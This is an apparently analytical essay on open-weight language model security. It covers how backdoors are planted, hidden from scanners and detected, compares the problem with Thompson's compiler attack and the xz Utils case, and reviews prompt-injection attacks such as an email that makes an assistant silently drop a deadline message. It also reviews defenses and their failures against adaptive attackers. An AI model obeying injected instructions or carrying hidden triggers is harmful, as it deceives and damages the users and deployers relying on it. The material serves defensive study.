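A tester who tries prompts at random has almost no chance of finding a backdoor's trigger. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, there are 50,000⁵ possible triggers, or about 3 × 10²³. At a million prompts an hour, the tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ hours on average to find the right one. In Anderson's formula, a flaw this rare adds almost nothing to the failure rate, so the model would look very reliable even though the attacker could make it fail at will.

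Openness also stops being neutral. In Anderson's argument, secrecy slows both sides and the effects cancel. With a planted flaw, it slows only the defenders. Suppose that inspecting the weights would reveal the backdoor after 10,000 hours on average, and that defenders without the weights would need five times as long. After 10,000 hours, the chance that the backdoor remains undiscovered is

with the weights: e^(−1) = 37%

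without them: e^(−0.2) = 82%

The attacker knows the same things in both cases. This is a better argument for openness than Anderson's model gives for ordinary software, provided that defenders have a method better than guessing.

Released weights cannot be recalled, which helps these defenders as well as misusers. Someone who published a backdoored model cannot replace the copies others have downloaded with a version that hides the backdoor better, so researchers can try every new detection method on the same file.

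Openness still has some drawbacks here. Another criminal might find the trigger and use it before deployers replace the model. Attackers can also try published detection methods on their own models before releasing them.

### Checking that the file is the right one

The easiest check is to confirm that a downloaded file matches the developer's release. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. If the developer publishes the checksum where an impostor can't alter it, the hospital can calculate the checksum of its own copy and compare the two. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 would fail this test. With a trusted original, an investigator could also subtract one set of weights from the other to see which had changed.

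A checksum can't show that the developer was honest. Machines Against Humanity warns that a properly signed file can contain a deliberately backdoored model. People also have good reasons to want many altered models, such as versions fine-tuned for medicine or law. These models' checksums will differ from the original's, and honest fine-tuning may change so many weights that a list of differences doesn't reveal which changes are malicious.

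### Searching the weights for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for deployers who have only the model's files. It relies on their observations that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well and that a trigger tends to change how these models process a prompt.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that keep recurring and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. Each candidate x gets a score, averaged over several ordinary prompts:

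L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and falls when a trigger forces a particular response. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The Greek letters set how much each term counts. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

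The researchers tested the scanner mostly on models that they had backdoored themselves. It found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of these, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

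This success depended partly on the models responding to inexact triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. If one token were always enough in the earlier example, a tester could try the whole vocabulary in three minutes. Other models needed more of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

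Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. False alarms matter on a platform with many models. If 100 out of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

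A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Ordinary models contain many harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model switch languages. Semgrep makes a similar point about refusals, which developers add deliberately and some users regard as poisoning.

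The claim is too strong for backdoors with a fixed response, because Microsoft's scanner found those without being given the response in advance. But the objection partly holds for subtler behaviour. To recognise the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers had to measure how many security flaws the code contained. To recognise a backdoor that makes a model occasionally favour one company's products, someone would have to think of measuring that favouritism.

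A broad trigger is also harder to recover from memorised examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their triggers, using simpler sampling than Microsoft's, but did not test the complete scanner. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

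Tanveer built another scanner, which labelled four of five backdoored models correctly. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Such a tool can help an investigator decide where to look, but a hospital cannot rely on it to confirm that a model is safe to use.

Attackers who prepare for a particular method can defeat it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a trigger directly from the weights without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the researchers left some blocks of weights out of the backdoor training and disguised them, the method worked on none of 16. In the eight models disguised with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

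Traces of the trigger remained in the weights even then. Some parts of the scan ranked it first, but the rule for combining their results hid it. A better rule might catch the same models later.

### Backdoors that a full inspection cannot find

Better scanners may never catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide some backdoors from anyone with limited computing power. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells loan applicants small changes that guarantee approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

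In their definition, the trainer produces a classifier h and a key. Given any input x, the key lets the trainer find a nearly identical input x′ for which

h(x′) = −h(x)

where 1 means approve and −1 means reject. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h from a classifier that the company trained honestly.

One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the owner of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The trainer adds a part to the model that checks the input for a hidden valid signature. The bank could test applications for years without producing a valid signature by chance. Even if it saw some altered applications, it would not learn how to make new ones. But someone who could examine the model's internal workings might notice the signature checker.

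Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The altered numbers look random to anyone who cannot solve certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are extremely hard.

Kerckhoffs's principle favours the attacker here. Unlike a model's refusals, a cryptographic backdoor depends on a secret key, so whoever planted the backdoor can publish every weight without revealing how to use it.

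The proofs of complete undetectability cover particular methods for training simple networks with one hidden layer, not large language models. But they do rule out a general guarantee that anyone with access to the weights can find every backdoor. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

They suggest that the trainer could instead prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that someone else supplied. This would take considerably more computing than ordinary training, and it would not suit a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure.

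An outsider who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who do this with labelled examples showing which inputs should set off the backdoor. If a model can learn the attacker's rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of examples can repeat the training and learn it too. The attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this, as the attacker and defender both succeeded with a simple secret rule and both failed with a cryptographically hard one.

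Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. The result therefore does not show that anyone can find an unused backdoor. A malicious trainer can also avoid the limit by writing the rule directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. A compiler is a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the operating system Unix, described a compiler with a backdoor that did not appear in its source code. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code that made both changes. Someone could read the source code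 of both programs, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor every time they compiled them.

Developers faced a simpler version of this attack in 2015. Some in China had downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, from local websites because the downloads were faster. The copies secretly put malicious code into the developers' apps. The security company FireEye counted more than 4,000 infected apps.

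Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a test for Thompson's kind of backdoor. The investigator has a suspect compiler and the source code from which someone supposedly built it, and needs another compiler, preferably from an unrelated group:

1. Use the other compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result should do the same job as the suspect compiler, though the file will probably look different.
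2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler.

If the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler and compiling always gives the same result, the two files should match exactly. A hidden backdoor would produce a mismatch unless the other compiler contained a matching attack. A match means that people who read the source code are examining what the computer runs, though the source code itself could still be harmful.

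### How an outsider caught the xz Utils backdoor

In the best-known recent case, an outsider found a software backdoor without reading through the code. xz Utils, a set of open source compression tools, comes with many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the project's trust, then added a backdoor in February 2024. It let whoever held a secret key run commands through OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely.

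Andres Freund, a software developer who did not work on xz, noticed that remote logins on his machine were unusually slow. He traced the delay to xz and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, before it reached most stable versions of Linux. Distributors then went back to earlier versions of xz.

The attacker used the project's openness to join it, and the malicious release went out even though other people could read the code. But once Freund had a clue, he could examine the program, identify the responsible files and show others what he had found.

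A backdoor in a model's weights might not cause a noticeable delay, because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not a trigger is present. An investigator who found strange behaviour also could not trace it to a few readable lines of code. Deployers could still respond as Linux distributors did, by going back to a version they trusted.

### Whether retraining is the equivalent of Wheeler's test

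Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, argued in July 2026 that a company can't reverse engineer a model the way it can a suspicious program. It cited Thompson's lecture as a reason to distrust any model whose history nobody can check, and called for independent auditors with access to training data and methods.

The security blog flyingpenguin replied in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that the important question is whether someone has tampered with the model. It argued that checksums and signatures deal with altered copies, and that methods such as probes need access to the weights. The blog proposed retraining a model from verified data as the equivalent of Wheeler's test. Such retraining is possible only if the developer publishes the data as well as the weights.

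flyingpenguin is right that open weights make many checks possible. A hospital that uses a closed model cannot run Microsoft's scanner on it, or even confirm that the provider is still serving the same model as yesterday. But the blog's example of a probe that was more than 99% accurate comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, which is weak evidence about an attacker who expects an inspection. Semgrep also overstates its case when it cites the 250-document study as proof of persistent behaviour, since Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived later training.

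Retraining would help against some adversaries and not others:

| Who planted the backdoor? | Would comparing checksums with the developer's release catch it? | Could retraining from the published data catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uploaded an altered copy | Yes | Yes, but a checksum is much cheaper |
| The developer, by tampering with the weights or random numbers | No | Possibly, if the auditor uses honest random numbers and can recognise the difference |
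| An outsider who poisoned the data | No | No, because the new model can learn the same backdoor |

Wheeler's test gives a clear answer because the two files should be identical. Two training runs usually produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them, because training uses random numbers and large computer systems round their calculations slightly differently from run to run. An auditor would have to control the randomness and rounding or decide whether the remaining differences were suspicious, which brings back the problem of finding a backdoor. Wheeler's test also requires someone to check the compiler's source code, which is short enough for people to read. The auditor would have to check the training data in the same way, and nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens to find 250 bad documents.

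Few auditors could afford to repeat a leading model's training, and most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. An auditor who did succeed would have their own model and would no longer need the suspect one.

Retraining is much more practical for the fine-tuned variants that people upload to hosting platforms. If someone publishes a version of Llama for medical notes, along with the few thousand training examples and the settings used, an auditor could read all the examples and repeat the fine-tuning from Meta's original with little compute. This would make it harder for the uploader to add a backdoor, but it would not reveal one already in Meta's model.

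## Outside attackers against organisations that run open models

People who had no part in making a model can attack a company that runs it, even if the model has no backdoor. If the model reads the company's email or answers its customers, strangers can attack it through the text they send. They can also look for flaws in the program that runs the model. As in the web server example, the company controls the running copy and wants it repaired, although a weakness in a model is much harder to fix than a flaw in a program.

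### Instructions hidden in an email

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read while doing its job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an account of a public competition to fool AI assistants, describes a scenario in which an employee asks an assistant to check an inbox for anything urgent. One message looks like an advertisement but contains instructions to the assistant. The assistant follows them by marking a genuine email about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of its summary. The employee sees nothing odd and misses the deadline.

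Someone who jailbreaks a model wants the harmful answer. In a prompt injection, the person using the model is the victim.

Websites once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can now mark which part is data, and the database will never run that part as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why this remedy isn't available for language models. The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C thinks developers can make prompt injection less likely and less harmful but may never eliminate it.

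Attackers have begun to hide malicious instructions for AI assistants in public web pages. Google searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month and saw such instructions rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Google and the security company Forcepoint found attempts to make assistants send payments and delete files, but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

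### Rehearsing on an identical copy

An attacker who knows which open-weight model a company uses can download it and practise in private. In the competition, about one in 21 attempts against Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 succeeded. At that rate, someone practising on a company's live assistant would leave about 20 failed attempts for every success. David C advises companies to log failed actions because attackers usually have to refine their attacks, and the failures can reveal them. An attacker with a private copy can refine the attack there and send the company only a message that has already worked on the copy.

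An attack that works on the attacker's copy of a model may still fail against the company's copy. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs of open models and found no case where jailbreaks carried over poorly between very similar models, which suggests that they would carry over well between identical copies. But models usually choose their words partly at random, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. The attacker also doesn't have the company's instructions to the model, its filters or its list of tools, because none of these come with the download. Competitors could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks, so their success rates are higher than a real outsider should expect.

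The weights themselves give attackers a limited advantage. An attacker who has them can calculate which changes to a message would make the model more likely to obey it, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found such calculations unreliable and recommends methods that work directly on the text. Attackers can use those methods on closed models too, but they have to send every attempt through the provider's service, where someone may notice and close the account.

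### Patches and containment

The company has the same file as the attacker, so it can run the same rehearsals. What it can do with the results varies:

| Measure | What it changes | Patch or containment? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nothing by itself | Neither, but the other measures depend on it |
| Filtering what the model reads | A separate program blocks text that looks like an attack | Containment. The model may still obey whatever gets through |
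| Checking what the model produces | Ordinary code blocks forbidden results, such as a reply containing a password | Containment, and dependable for results that a simple rule can describe |
| Limiting the model's tools | The model can do less when someone fools it | Containment |
| Retraining | The weights | A patch for the attacks the model learns to resist, and often only for those |
| Replacing the model | All the weights | Removes the old model's weaknesses and brings in the new one's |
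| Updating the software that runs the model | The faulty code | A true patch |

David C passes on a rule for limiting tools, which is that a model that reads text from someone should have no more power than that person has. A stranger can send the company an email but can't mark its messages as read, so an assistant that reads strangers' emails shouldn't be able to either. This makes the assistant less convenient for the company. The rule also stops only half of the attack in the example, because an assistant with no tools can still leave the deadline out of its summary. To guard against that, the company could have ordinary code list every unread message from a known client, whatever the model writes.

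Retraining comes closest to repairing the model. The usual method is to train the model to ignore attacks that have worked, but more attacks don't always produce a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The test was small and used tasks chosen because they were easy to break, but the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

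The researchers suspect that much of the larger collection repeated a few tricks in different words. When they rewarded the tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their messages over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

Replacing a model with a newer one can help a lot. In a set of attacks from the competition, 16% worked against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are closed, but a company that runs an open model can also switch to a newer one. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because nobody had designed any of those attacks against Gemini 3 Pro.

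### How the defences held up in tests

Defences that do well against a fixed list of attacks often fail once attackers can adapt. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, an open-weight model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. Attackers got past three of the four filters tested more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, in which all eight defences failed more than half the time.

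These tests assumed determined attackers with plenty of computing power, so they show that the defences can be beaten but not that most people will beat them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attempts. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* likewise treats them as a safety net, like the firewalls that screen traffic to badly written websites.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks by a program that tried to extract secrets and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check on the model's replies, written in conventional code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited that kind of defence, since a program can easily recognise a known password but can't easily tell whether a summary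 has left out an important email.

Models themselves have improved, though unevenly. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks from the same contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

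Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from a group of AI agents that search for attacks together and share notes. It could reliably fool even models that had resisted human attackers well, though the researchers had switched off Gemini's external protections. Every model became easier to fool as the attacking agents became more capable. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash had remarkably low resistance despite high scores on capability tests.

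Smaller open models do badly as well. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The closed models are also larger, so the gap may reflect size as much as openness. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it more likely to follow hidden instructions, and Dziemian and colleagues think robustness depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are. Still, a company that picks an open model today will often start with a weaker defence.

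### How far weaknesses carry over

Someone who wants to attack a closed model could develop an attack on an open one and hope that it carries over. Prompt injections carry over much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked on more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern, with attacks that beat GPT-5 carrying over 82.5% of the time on average and those that beat the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 only 39.1%.

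Some jailbreaks have transferred to closed models more easily. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), jailbreaks that worked on the open Qwen3-8B also worked 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates for six other methods were between 2% and 52%. Both targets were smaller than their developers' best models, so this is weak evidence about the strongest closed models. In *JailBound* (2026), jailbreaks found on a Qwen model worked on other Qwen and Llama models about 24% to 57% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were among the hardest to affect, with Gemini in between.

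Open weights therefore seem to put other users of open models at more risk than customers of the best-defended closed models. But keeping all weights private wouldn't fully protect companies with weak models, since an attack developed against a strong closed model will often work on weaker ones too.

Warning those companies is harder too. The competition's organisers gave each closed developer the attacks on its own models, and the developer can retrain those models for every customer at once. Nobody has a list of the companies that run Qwen. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, which lets those companies test their own copies but also gives attackers examples to use.

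### Flaws in the software that runs the model

The programs that companies use to run downloaded models, such as Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp, are often open source. Their flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, which maintainers can correct in an update.

In May 2026, The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) described a flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory, including passwords for other services and parts of users' conversations. It probably affected more than 300,000 servers. According to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026), Ollama's developers had fixed the flaw fairly quickly after the security company Cyera reported it, but they didn't label the new version a security update. A request for an official vulnerability number then went unanswered for months, so automatic scanners couldn't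 flag the flaw and many operators put off the update. Anyone who studied the code changes could have found the flaw in the meantime. Publishing the code helped defenders less than it should have because nobody told them the fix mattered.

In October, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reported another flaw, which let strangers exhaust a vLLM server's memory. In November, the company VulnCheck disclosed a critical flaw in an optional part of llama.cpp that could let an attacker run code on the server. The corrected version had come out two days earlier, according to *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026). But two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater were still unfixed when researchers published them after waiting 90 days.

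Criminals have also found an easier way in that doesn't rely on a programming mistake. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reported that operators had changed a setting and left their servers open to the internet without a password. Attackers were already using some of them to produce spam and malicious software, and selling access to others. About half of the servers let the model use tools, for example to run code. The operators could block access from the internet in minutes by restoring the original setting.

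### How quickly fixes arrive

A company can install a corrected version of llama.cpp the day it comes out, and the model should give much the same answers as before. The Ollama case shows that many companies will take longer, mostly because they notice the update late or put off installing it.

New weights take more work to adopt. A new version can change every answer the model gives, so the company has to repeat any fine-tuning it did on the old model and test its product again. Reliable figures on how quickly companies adopt new weights are hard to find. The company may also wait a long time for the developer to release them. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about ten weeks after GLM-5.2, and Kurakin and colleagues found the newer model easy to fool. A company with the staff and computers could retrain its own copy sooner.

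### Which of Anderson's assumptions hold

Anderson's result, in which openness helps both sides equally, needs someone who wants each flaw fixed and a fix that reaches the running copy. The company satisfies the first condition for its software and its model alike. The other conditions separate the two:

| Assumption | Software that runs the model | The model's response to hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
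| Flaws are independent | Roughly | No. Thousands of working attacks may use the same few tricks |
| People find flaws at random | Roughly | No. Attackers learn from failures and reuse what works |
| Developers fix each flaw at once | No, but often before or soon after disclosure | No. Retraining is slow and may block only some versions of an attack |
| The fix reaches the running copy | Yes, once the company updates | Yes, once the company retrains or replaces the model |
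| Fixed flaws don't return | Usually | Uncertain, because further training can change any behaviour |

Researchers dispute whether repairs can ever use up a model's weaknesses, as they can use up flaws in some well-maintained software.

Anderson's argument applies to the serving software with the same reservations as for any other open source program, including the delays he worried about. Security professionals interviewed for *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) said they expected to be finding and patching holes "forever".

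When the target is the model itself, equal access to the weights doesn't yet help the company as much as the attacker. Both could run the same automated search and find the same attack at the same time. The attacker can use it that day, while the company may need weeks to retrain the model and can't be sure that a reworded version won't work. In the meantime, though, the company can take away the model's tools or switch it off, which the victims of a misuser can't do.
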